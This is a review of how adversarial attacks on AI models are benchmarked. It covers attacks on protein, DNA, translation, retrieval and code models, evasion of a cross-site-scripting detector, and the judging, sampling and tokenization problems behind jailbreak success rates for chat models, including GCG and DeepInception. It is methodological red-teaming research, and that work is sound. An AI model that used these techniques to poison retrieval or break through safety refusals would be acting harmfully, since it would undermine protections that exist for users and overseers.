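BBA had a higher success rate than TextFooler's 85.8% at every block size, so its lead doesn't depend on which size was chosen. But its low modification rate comes entirely from the clean-up stage. Before that stage, BBA changed 9.3% of the amino acids, three times as many as TextFooler. A clean-up stage could follow any attack, and with one, TextFooler might have changed fewer amino acids than BBA.

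BBA uses fewer queries in large part because of how it ranks positions. If the adapted TextFooler still deletes every position in turn, it uses about 411 queries on a protein of average length before it tries any substitutes. BBA deletes blocks of 20 positions and needs about 21 queries. That difference of 390 queries is larger than BBA's lead at any of the three levels. BBA also needed only 105 queries, including the ranking, to find a first success, but the clean-up then added 188.

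With blocks of two, the reported total before clean-up is 186 queries, but ranking alone should take about 206 on a protein of average length. The proteins at level 1 may be shorter than average, or the program may not count every deletion as a query. The discrepancy hardly matters in the main test, because adding 21 queries to BBA's total would still leave it at little more than half of TextFooler's.

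### Whether the altered protein keeps its label

The validity of these success rates depends on the threshold meant to keep each protein's true class unchanged. Lee and colleagues don't give its value, but the example they print suggests that it was permissive, because it includes substitutions that a biochemist looking for harmless ones would be unlikely to try first. BBA changed four amino acids to turn the prediction from "non-enzyme" to "enzyme". One change replaced isoleucine, which repels water, with arginine, which carries a positive charge, and two others introduced tryptophan, the bulkiest of the standard amino acids.

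Whether a success is genuine also depends on the direction of the change. Four arbitrary exchanges are very unlikely to turn an ordinary protein into a working enzyme, so the success in the printed example is probably genuine. But a single exchange in an enzyme's active site can destroy its activity. If the model then answers "non-enzyme", it may be right, yet the attack is counted as a success. Reporting the two directions separately would show how many of the level 0 successes are doubtful for this reason. The problem affects both BBA and TextFooler, so it casts more doubt on the success rates than on the ranking.

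A later test of a protein model drops the idea of synonyms altogether. In 2026, Niloy, Aydin and Moazzam, in *Probing Adversarial Robustness of Protein Language Models*, replaced randomly chosen amino acids with any others and measured the effect on ESM-2, a model that learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. They used a small version of ESM-2 and eight proteins or fragments of 10 to 76 amino acids. Their score is perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the amino acids in a chain more surprising:

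perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log P(a_i | the rest of the chain)),

where n is the length of the chain and P is the probability that the model gives to the amino acid actually at position i. Average perplexity rose by 9.9% at a mutation rate of 1%, by 11.9% at 5% and by 23.5% at 10%.

These figures aren't attack success rates, and it is doubtful whether they show a failure at all, because a good model of natural proteins should assign a low probability to a random mutation. The rise in perplexity also depends on the length of the chain, because the formula divides by it. If a mutation replaces an amino acid with one whose predicted probability is 100 times lower, and the other predictions stay the same, perplexity rises by 6% in a chain of 76 amino acids and by 58% in a chain of 10.

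The mutation rates are also misleading on such short chains. The program rounds the number of changes down but always makes at least one, so a nominal rate of 1% means one changed amino acid in every protein tested, which is 1.3% of the longest chain and 10% of the shortest. The same rule gives five of the eight proteins exactly one change at the 5% rate. Niloy and colleagues acknowledge the problem for chains of up to 34 amino acids and recommend using chains of at least 100 in future. Random substitution would still be a useful control for a test like the one on EC50, because it would show how much of an attack's success depends on search.

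### Text attacks on DNA models

*GenoArmory* tests four attacks on DNA models. BERT-Attack and TextFooler come from text research, and PGD (projected gradient descent) comes from image research. PGD uses the victim model's gradients to make many small changes to the input. Only the fourth attack, FIMBA, was designed for genomic data. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) introduced it in *FIMBA* for models that diagnose cancer and COVID-19.

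The victim models are five DNA language models, each fine-tuned on 26 classification datasets with sequences of 70 to 1,000 letters. The tasks include recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on.

| Attack | Average success rate | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 99.0% | 96.2–99.9% |
| TextFooler | 94.7% | 88.5–99.5% |
| PGD | 39.1% | 34.4–47.9% |
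| FIMBA | 37.1% | 30.4–41.1% |

Oddly, the attack made for genomics, FIMBA, did worst. *GenoArmory* suggests that the cause may be "constraints in the released FIMBA code" and the way FIMBA's creators evaluated it. Such faults can make a baseline look weak, but *GenoArmory* doesn't name the constraints or test the attack without them, so the explanation remains a guess.

A more basic problem is that the FIMBA attack wasn't made for DNA letters. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used it to attack models of gene expression, whose input is a list of numbers showing how active each gene is. For each sample, FIMBA looks for a similar one that the model misclassifies. It then picks the most influential genes using SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, and moves their values most or all of the way towards those of the misclassified sample. If a gene's value is −0.2 in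 the original and 0.7 in the other sample, the attack changes it to about 0.6 or 0.7, depending on how one reads the paper's description.

DNA letters such as A and G have no comparable intermediate values. A version of FIMBA for DNA might copy letters from the misclassified sequence, or change the numbers that a model uses to represent those letters. *GenoArmory* doesn't describe which approach it used. The 37.1% score it reports for FIMBA therefore comes from an unspecified adaptation, and is weak evidence of how strong the attack is on the data it was made for.

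FIMBA's reported advantage over other attacks has a similar weakness. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi compared it with two other attacks that don't need gradients, a pixel attack and ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries. Neither did much damage, and on the cancer data the victim models kept at least 97% accuracy after either attack. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi say they tried to match the original papers' settings but modified some attacks to get better and faster results. For example, they replaced the pixel attack's search method because the original was too slow.

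The ZOO and pixel attack baselines for FIMBA were built with the help of ART, a library whose version of the APGD attack scored much lower than AdvLib's in the image benchmark by Cinà and colleagues. That is a reason to check the baselines against another implementation, though it doesn't show that they were faulty. The attacks also changed the samples by different amounts. FIMBA's effect grew sharply once it altered more than 400 genes, while the samples altered by ZOO and the pixel attack remained almost identical to the originals. Comparing the attacks at the same number of altered genes would be more informative.

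### What the DNA scores leave out

The high scores of the two text attacks are hard to interpret because *GenoArmory* doesn't explain what it uses on DNA in place of TextFooler's word embedding and sentence encoder, or which model suggests BERT-Attack's replacements. The paper's formal definition limits the distance between the original and altered sequences to a value ε, but the description of the experiments gives neither that value nor any biological rule. The implementation notes list the size of each victim model but not the attack settings, which users load from separate parameter files.

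*GenoArmory* also reports no modification rates. In its analysis of BERT-Attack on DNABERT-2, one of the models, the attack changes tokens, the chunks into which the model splits a sequence. A token can contain several nucleotides, so a single substitution may change several at once. BERT-Attack's 99% could reflect a few well-chosen changes per sequence or a rewrite of nearly the whole sequence.

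*GenoArmory* defines success rate as the relative drop in accuracy, which needs careful interpretation when a task has only two answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a task with equal numbers of promoters and other sequences. An attack that only scrambled the input would leave the model guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. That is a relative drop of 37.5%, close to the averages for PGD and FIMBA. A scrambling control would show whether these two attacks do more than add noise. BERT-Attack and TextFooler do, because a model's accuracy can fall well below 50% only if the attack pushes it towards the wrong answer.

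The averages hide large differences between datasets. Against the model HyenaDNA, PGD's success rate was 25% or less on 14 datasets and at least 90% on the other 12, so its average of 47.9% is far from its rate on any of them. Against the same model, TextFooler had a 100% success rate on most datasets but 0.74% on one of the mouse datasets. Such results could reflect real differences between the tasks or a setting that suits some datasets and disables the attack on others, and ranking attacks in a benchmark requires finding out which.

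The numerical precision of the victim model can change a baseline's score. On DNABERT-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 92.4% to 19.9% when the model used 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. BERT-Attack's fell from 96.2% to 59.5%. *GenoArmory* presents the lower precision as a possible defence. It can also make comparisons between attacks unfair, because a paper that ran TextFooler on the 8-bit model and quoted a competitor's score on the full-precision one would make TextFooler look weak.

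Krishnan and Rangarajan took more account of biology in a project that began at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. They attacked a promoter classifier built on DNABERT-2 with a genetic algorithm that changes a few letters in each 300-letter sequence. The algorithm is designed to keep the proportion of G and C steady and leave known regulatory patterns intact. It also favours substitutions between A and G and between C and T, which are common in evolution. This conflicts with keeping the proportion steady, because each such substitution adds or removes one G or C. The proportion stays exactly the same only if these additions and removals are equal in number.

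The attack succeeded on 20% to 50% of the sequences by changing two or three letters, depending on the target and the round of training. In *GenoArmory*, BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded between 28% and 97% of the time on DNABERT-2's three promoter datasets, which have sequences of the same length. The two sets of results aren't comparable because the constraints and scoring rules differ. Krishnan and Rangarajan use stricter constraints, which should lower their success rate, but they also count an attack as a success if the model's confidence falls far enough, even if its answer is still right. All such tests rely on the assumption that the changes preserve biological function. Krishnan and Rangarajan acknowledge that their constraints are only proxies for this and suggest laboratory checks as a next step.

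## Replications in spelling attacks, translation, retrieval and code, 2023–2025

*GenoArmory* did not test FIMBA without the constraints that may have weakened it. Researchers in other areas ran tests of that kind between 2023 and 2025. One group removed an attack's rules one at a time, others reran old programs or changed the definition of success, and another rebuilt an attack after failing to get its code.

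### Letter rules in spelling attacks

Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2019 that spelling attacks could be countered by correcting misspelled words before passing them to the classifier. In 2020, Jones and colleagues proposed sorting words into clusters and giving the classifier the cluster instead of the word, so that many misspellings leave the classifier's input unchanged.

Both groups tested their defences against attacks that followed five rules:

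1. Change no word more than once.
2. Leave the first character of each word alone.
3. Leave the last character alone.
4. Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
5. Use only lower-case English letters.

The rules draw on reading research and are meant to keep every word recognisable. They also forbid ordinary mistakes such as adding or deleting a space.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested both defences with and without the rules. They used Charmer, their own greedy spelling attack, against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The table shows Charmer's success rates.

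| Rules in force | Spelling corrector | Word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| All but the limit of one change per word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All but the first-character rule | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All but the last-character rule | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All but the short-word rule | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| All but the lower-case rule | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

When the attack is limited to the five rules, undefended BERT has about 3% accuracy after the attack, while the model with word clusters has 83%. If the attack may also use spaces, capitals and other symbols, the accuracy of the model with word clusters falls to less than 2%.

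The rules distort the results for these defences because the defences work mainly against the misspellings that the rules allow. On undefended BERT the rules hardly matter, as Charmer succeeds 96.7% of the time with them and 100% without, so testing only an undefended model would not reveal the distortion.

The rules are meant to prevent one-letter changes that turn a word into a different word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a sentence can keep its meaning even if one of its words doesn't. They report that successful attacks changed only one or two characters on average and that the altered sentences kept high encoder similarity scores. This evidence is incomplete, because a one-letter change can turn "not" into "now", and Herel and colleagues found that encoders often give opposites high similarity scores. The 100% success rates are therefore upper limits. But even if human raters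 rejected half of the successes against word clusters, the attack would still succeed on 50% of the sentences instead of 1%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared an unrestricted Charmer with Pruthi and colleagues' older attack, which follows the same five rules. On undefended SST-2, the older attack succeeded on 90.9% of the sentences and Charmer on 100%. Under the five rules, Charmer succeeded on 96.7%, so about a third of its nine-point lead came from not having to follow them. The original version of the older attack also allowed replacements only from neighbouring keys on the keyboard, so the remaining lead may still slightly overstate Charmer's advantage.

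On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the gap was far larger, at 17.7% against 97.7%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the baselines with default settings, and their results table has no QNLI run of Charmer under the rules. When the older attack succeeded, it changed an average of 1.6 characters on QNLI but 6.3 on AG News. A limit on the number of changes could have stopped it early on QNLI, in which case the 80-point gap is weak evidence of how well it searches.

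### Correct translations counted as errors

An attack on a translation system can be counted as a success because success is badly defined, rather than because the constraints on the attack are too loose. A targeted attack tries to cause an error on one chosen word. Some papers count a success when a word that doesn't belong in the translation appears, and others when a word that does belong disappears. Both kinds of paper compare the translation of the altered sentence with the correct translation of the original.

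Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, point out that an attack may change the correct translation. If it adds "sleeping" to an English sentence, the Chinese word for "sleep" should appear in the translation, and if it deletes "working", the word for "work" should disappear. The system has translated correctly in both cases, but the evaluation credits the attack with causing an error.

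To find out how often this happens, Wu and colleagues attacked a translation model with 1,418 English sentences and used a bilingual dictionary to check the successes. They called a success invalid if the attack had added or removed the English counterpart of the target word. They then ran the attacks again under a new definition with three conditions:

- The attack must leave the chosen English word in place and may change only the others.
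- None of the dictionary's translations of that word may appear in the output. "Working" has several, and a switch from one to another could be correct in the new sentence.
- The altered sentence must be fluent and meaningful.

| Attack | Success, old definition | Invalid successes | Success without them (calculated) | Success, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 47.2% |
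| TextFooler variant | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| Targeted Flips | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% | 34.5% |
| Random replacement | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% | 10.6% |

Under the old definition, Seq2Sick had to make a word appear, and the other three attacks had to make one disappear. The TextFooler variant uses gradients to choose which words to change.

Random replacement swaps 30% of the tokens without looking for a weakness. It still beat Targeted Flips, an attack designed for the task, under the old definition, but came last by a wide margin under the new one. Attacks evidently scored higher under the old definition if they damaged the sentence.

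The order of the two designed attacks in the "disappear" group also changed. The TextFooler variant led Targeted Flips by 39 points under the old definition and trailed it by 1.7 points under the new one. But when the victim model was an older LSTM translator, the TextFooler variant stayed ahead, by 45.1% to 33.9%.

The first and last columns aren't an exact before-and-after comparison because the new test had 2,263 cases, included only words the model initially translated correctly, and used up to three target words per sentence. Wu and colleagues also had to reverse Seq2Sick's objective so that it removed a word instead of inserting one. These changes could move the rates by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 84.6% to 32.8%.

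Wu and colleagues' own attack, TWGA, succeeded in 72.9% of cases under the new definition. It beat Targeted Flips and the TextFooler variant partly because it was less constrained. Its edits came to 12.2% of sentence length, compared with 6.9% for Targeted Flips and 7.8% for the TextFooler variant, and Wu and colleagues say the baselines' substitution rules limit the edits they can make. TWGA's lead over Seq2Sick is more convincing, since Seq2Sick made larger changes (14.6%) and still succeeded less often.

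The success rates also leave out the third condition. Human raters judged each attack's versions of 100 sentences on which every attack had succeeded. They rated 34% of TWGA's versions fully meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. For the other attacks, 21% to 30% were fully meaningful. So even the corrected rates probably include sentences in which the chosen word no longer has a clear meaning to translate.

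In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) report that their word-insertion attack succeeds on more than 75% of sentences, a higher rate than Seq2Sick. Wu and colleagues did not run this attack, so its share of invalid successes is unknown. It has a term that keeps the altered sentence similar to the original, which may or may not make it less likely to add the target word's English counterpart. Its lead over Seq2Sick could therefore reflect a stronger attack or more invalid successes.

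### HotFlip and the cost of slow code

A dense retriever is a search system that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds passages to the collection so that the retriever returns them for queries they don't answer. Zhong and colleagues built such an attack on HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses a model's gradients to estimate which single replacement in a text will hurt the model's performance most. The attack succeeds on a query if at least one added passage appears in the top 20 results.

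In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the code of Zhong and colleagues and compared it with a faster version they wrote. The table shows success rates with 10 and 50 added passages on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Retriever | 10, published | 10, rerun | 10, faster version | 50, published | 50, rerun | 50, faster version |
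|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 52.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| DPR-nq | 3.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| DPR-mul | 10.6% | 7.0% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| ANCE | 14.7% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the results are largely reproducible. That is fair for Contriever, DPR-mul and ANCE, but on DPR-nq the rerun reached less than half the published rate, which was already low.

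Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with further training, is the exception. With one added passage, the published success rate was 0.5% and the rerun's was 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper and wrote to ask, but got no reply. A different setting or a different copy of the model seems more likely, because one typing error can't explain why the rerun's rates were higher with 1, 10 and 50 passages on two datasets. On the second dataset, the published rate with 50 passages was 34.9% and the rerun's was 95.3%.

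Whatever its cause, the gap between the published and rerun results shows the risk of quoting a baseline instead of running it. A new attack that succeeded on 70% of the queries with ten passages would score 17.5 points above the published figure for Contriever-ms but 14 points below the rerun.

The faster version cut the time needed to write a single 50-token passage on one graphics processor from about four hours to about 15 minutes. The original program spent most of its time comparing the passage with each query separately. The faster version compares it with the average of a group of queries, which gives the same result as averaging the separate similarities because these retrievers measure similarity with a dot product.

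Slow code can weaken a baseline even when it is correct, because researchers have time for fewer passages, search steps and repeated runs. Suppose a lab has 40 processor-hours to run HotFlip as a baseline against ANCE. The original program can generate ten passages in that time, for a success rate of about 14%. The faster version can generate 50 passages in 12.5 hours and reach 43%. A paper that used 50 passages for its own quick attack and ten for HotFlip would report a large lead, mostly because the HotFlip code was slow.

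Five runs with 50 passages, on five retrievers and two datasets, would take 10,000 processor-hours with the original code and 625 with the faster version. Li and colleagues had the computing resources for only one run of the original code with 50 passages, so they could not estimate how much those results vary by chance. This variation can be large, at least with few passages. On Contriever with a single passage, the faster version averaged 73.1% with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points, so a single run could have made it look much worse.

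A researcher might also save time by stopping the search early. Zhong and colleagues allowed 5,000 search steps, while a later paper on a related attack used 3,000 by default. Li and colleagues found that more steps generally raise the success rate, especially when the attacker adds only one passage. A results table that lists "HotFlip" without the number of steps therefore omits information readers need to judge the baseline's strength.

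Most of the four hours was due to how one program implemented the method, and a rewrite made the same method 16 times faster. Attackers pay for computing too, so a comparison at equal running time would be reasonable if that time reflected what the method has to compute.

The confirmed results apply only to an attacker with full access to the retriever. When Li and colleagues tested the added passages on a retriever other than the one they were written for, most success rates were 0.0%.

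### Five attacks on models of code

Attacks can also rank differently by running time than by query count. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023), Du, Wen and colleagues ran five attacks on three language models for program code. The models had to find security flaws, recognise copied code and summarise what a function does. Four of the attacks rename variables, functions and other identifiers. The fifth, StyleTransfer, which Du and colleagues assembled from several published attacks, rearranges the code without changing what it does.

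Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change how a program runs, so a program with a security flaw still has it after the renaming. There is therefore much less doubt about the correct label than there is for altered reviews and proteins.

Du and colleagues gave each renaming attack 30 candidate names per identifier and removed the cap on how many identifiers one of the attacks, ACCENT, could rename. They attacked only inputs that the model already handled correctly. Other settings, such as the number of search rounds, still followed the original papers, so the comparison was only partly matched.

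| Attack | Success, all tasks | Success without summaries (calculated) | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.8% | 41.5% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 38.8% | 25.7% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 36.4% | 31.3% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 20.3% | 9.4% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.1% | 9.7% | 446 | 14.7 |

StyleTransfer used about a quarter as many queries as MHM but took more than three times as long, because it spends most of its time rewriting code. Which attack appears more efficient therefore depends on whether the comparison limits queries or time.

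The summary task should be considered separately because readers use names to understand what a function is for. A renamed function may reasonably get a different summary, but the attack counts as successful if that summary has no measured overlap with the reference summary. MHM succeeded on 88.8% of one model's summaries by changing up to three function names and parameters. ACCENT moves ahead of WIR-Random when this task is excluded.

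ALERT picks new names that fit the surrounding code, while MHM and WIR-Random choose them at random, and ALERT's altered programs look more natural. Du and colleagues then built BeamAttack, which chooses names the way ALERT does but searches differently. Over 18 tests, its success rate was about 21% higher than ALERT's in relative terms. MHM's rate was 185% higher than ALERT's in the main comparison. The two figures come from different sets of tests, but they suggest that the choice of allowed names affects success more than the search does, as the choice of allowed words did for TextFooler. ALERT's low rate therefore doesn't mean that its search is poor.

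### A near-perfect score in web security

In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts malicious code into a web page and visitors' browsers run it. Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a program to alter known attack strings until a neural network detector no longer flagged them. They reported that the detector missed 92% to nearly 100% of the altered strings (the escape rate).

*Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues, 2025) examined why these figures were so high. Chen and colleagues' code, models and full data were not available, and Chen and colleagues did not answer a request for them. Pasini and colleagues therefore wrote a new program, used a public dataset and a different training algorithm, and tested three of the five original detectors.

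The weak point was probably the detector's preprocessing step, which keeps only the 10% most frequent tokens in its training data and replaces all others with the same placeholder. Altered strings contain many unusual tokens, so preprocessing can erase the malicious part before it reaches the network. Pasini and colleagues checked for this by loading each string into a test page, before and after preprocessing, and looking for changes in the page's structure. They then retrained the attack with a penalty for strings that no longer worked after preprocessing.

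| Detector | Published escape rate | Replicated | Escapes ruined by preparation | Escape rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| LSTM | 92.0% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.2% | 98.3% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

For the simple network, the replication matched the reported result to two decimal places, but nearly all of the replicated escapes depended on the preparation step. Counting only strings that still worked after preparation would have cut the escape rates to between 2% and 7%. The placeholder made up about 45% of the tokens in the escaped strings and about 6% in unaltered ones.

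Most of the original escapes were real. Only 6% to 7% of the altered strings had stopped working before preparation, so most would have got past this detector and still done harm, as Pasini and colleagues point out. However, the published rates were weak evidence about the networks, because the same trick would work on any network behind that preparation step, and a defender could block it by rejecting strings with too many placeholders.

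After retraining, at most 0.11% of the escapes were ruined, and the escape rates stayed above 96%. The networks were as easy to fool as Chen and colleagues had claimed, although their experiment hadn't shown it. The check counts any change to the page's structure as a working attack, so it may pass some harmless strings, but it would have to be wrong very often to overturn this result.

### Understated, overstated and confirmed

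The table sorts the clearest cases by the direction of the error.

| Outcome | Case | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline understated | HotFlip on Contriever-ms, 10 passages | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| Attack understated, defence overstated | Charmer against word clusters | 1.0% | 100% |
| Attack overstated | TextFooler variant in translation | 84.6% | 32.8% |
| Attack overstated | Seq2Sick in translation | 59.2% | 47.2% |
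| Result confirmed | HotFlip on Contriever, 10 passages | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Result confirmed by a better test | Cross-site scripting, LSTM detector | 92.0% | 98.1% |

The comparison of code models doesn't fit any of these groups because Du and colleagues did not compare their success rates with the published ones.

The evidence is strongest for the spelling rules, because only the rules changed while the attack and the victim model stayed the same. It is weaker for HotFlip on Contriever-ms, because nobody knows why the published figures were low. It is also weaker for the exact size of the drop in translation, because the test cases changed along with the definition.

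As with BERT-Attack's similarity check, the measured success rate depends on whether a rule applies during the search or only afterwards. Targeted Flips had a success rate of 14.7% after its invalid successes were discarded, but 34.5% when it had to follow the new rule during its search. In the cross-site scripting study, the two rates on the LSTM detector were about 3% and 98%.

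## Language-model attacks rebuilt from papers and code, 2025–2026

When researchers attack a classifier of film reviews, a program can check the classifier's output against each review's correct label. A chat model's answer to a harmful request has no correct label, so researchers need another way to decide whether the model actually complied. Because one experiment can produce thousands of answers, they usually use a program called a judge. Two teams can therefore run the same attack on the same model, get the same answers and report different success rates if their judges differ.

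### How the judge changes the ranking

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are trained classifiers, or language models that score each answer against written criteria. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried one judge of each kind on eight attacks, using 50 harmful requests on each of three small open models, or 150 cases per attack.

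| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unaltered requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation scored highest of the eight attacks with the first two judges and lowest with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers it got from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. The classifier scored translation far higher than the third judge did and DeepInception far lower, so the two differed in more than strictness.

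The third judge follows the criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8,

and an answer needs more than 0.5 to count as a success. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, a failure, while a 3 and a 4 give 0.625. One point on one scale can therefore decide the result.

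Part of the disagreement may come from which answers each judge was given. When an attack produced several answers to a request, the phrase search counted the request as a success if any answer lacked a refusal, but the classifier was given only one answer, which a separate program had picked.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges against existing human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, of 400 answers, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that it finds.) The second set, of 330 answers, contains harder cases because it leaves out refusals. People had labelled 73 of these answers as successes. The counts below follow from the percentages that Mu reports for JADES, the best judge, and for the JailbreakBench judge.

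| | JADES | JailbreakBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes found | 67 | 55 |
| Failures counted as successes | 10 | 30 |
| Real successes missed | 6 | 18 |
| Success rate reported (22.1% by human labels) | 23.3% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge misclassified 48 answers, but its overall success rate is less than four points too high because 18 false failures partly offset 30 false successes. The errors may not offset each other within each attack. If most of the false successes came from one attack, as evidently happened with translation and the phrase search, that attack would rank higher than it should.

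Mu ran the criteria of five judges, including these two, on the same language model, so the results describe the criteria rather than the judges as released. A paper that names only "the JailbreakBench judge" leaves out the model that applies the criteria, and a different model could change the score again.

### Attempts and decoding settings

A chat model can answer the same request differently each time. Many papers count a request as broken if any one of several answers passes the judge. If each answer has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K answers is

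1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, the chance rises to about 60% over 90 answers, although the attack is no better. Judging errors build up in the same way. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly passes 5.8% of failed answers, the lowest rate Mu found on the first set, would pass at least one of ten failures about 45% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the judge with criteria. An informal manual check gave about 42%. An attack allowed 100 answers per request should therefore have to beat unaltered requests that also get 100 answers each, and many of its apparent successes might not require an attack.

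The same paper shows the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversing when the number of answers allowed per request changed. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could collect at most five answers, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers explains only part of the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each test once, on 50 requests, but an 82-point swing in the gap between the attacks is too large to put down to chance.

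If every request had the same 32% chance of success per answer, DeepInception would have reached about 85% with five answers. It reached only 66%, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others. This variation matters when papers count the best of many answers. For example, an attack that succeeds on 10% of single answers might always break the same ten requests in 100 and never the rest, in which case more answers won't help. If every request instead has a 10% chance, 20 answers will break about 88 of the 100.

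How much the chance of success varies between requests depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. In a test on 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that as the temperature rose, the chances on individual requests became much more varied, while the average success rate for single answers stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures. Two papers using different temperatures could therefore report similar success rates for single answers but very different rates for the best of 50. A baseline's description has to include the temperature, the number of answers and the judge.

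### Merged tokens and chat templates

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that puts 12 attacks in one framework, as TextAttack had done for attacks on classifiers. Its developers found faults in earlier programs, the least visible of which concerns how models split text into tokens.

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might treat "sun" as one token and "flower" as another. If the two words are joined without a space, it may produce a single token for "sunflower", so the model receives a different input even though the text is the same.

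Some attacks, such as GCG from 2023, search among tokens directly. A real attacker usually has to submit text, so a sequence of tokens is useful only if some text produces it. Earlier programs tested this by converting only the attack segment to text and back into tokens. A segment that passes this test can still merge with the words before or after it when the whole conversation is tokenized, so the toolbox checks the whole conversation.

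Its developers compared the two checks on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The older check, from a program called nanoGCG, rejected 54.7% of the candidates and the new one rejected 56.4%, a difference the paper rounds to 2%. That is about four more rejections in a typical run of 250 candidates, and 94% of runs had at least one extra rejection. In the worst cases, 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check could not be produced from text.

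This fault can bias a baseline in either direction. If researchers feed the winning tokens straight into the model, the attack's success rate is too high because it counts inputs that nobody could type. If they convert the tokens to text first, the model receives different tokens from those the search found, which may make an otherwise successful attack fail.

With all corrections in place, GCG's success rate rose by up to 28% on Llama-2-7B, the only model tested, with the same algorithm, model weights and requests. *AdversariaLLM* does not make clear whether the 28% means percentage points or a relative increase. The corrections also fixed misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers. The paper reports only their combined effect, so the share due to fixing the merged tokens is unknown. It could be small, since the new check changes so few candidates.

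Chat templates are another source of error. A template is the fixed text that a program puts around each message to mark who is speaking. The developers found model packages whose templates differed from the model maker's. Some templates insert the current date, so the same experiment can give the model a different input a day later. The paper lists templates among the faults in existing tools but does not measure their effect separately.

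Even processing several requests at once can change a model's answers. The toolbox's developers had Llama 3.1 8B always choose its most likely next token, which should remove all randomness. With a widely used library function, only 19% of the answers in a batch matched those the model gave when it handled one request at a time. With the toolbox's own function, 71% matched. The toolbox's function produced more matches on five of six models and slightly fewer on the sixth. These figures don't show how much the attack success rate would change, because a different answer isn't necessarily a more harmful one.

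### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Rewriting attacks by hand is slow, and new jailbreaks appear every month. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automated the work with AI agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. One agent turns the paper into a plan, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

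The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from released code. Fang and colleagues tested each attack on one victim model, matching the original paper's settings as closely as they could. The reproduction gap averaged +0.26 percentage points and ranged from −16 to +20.

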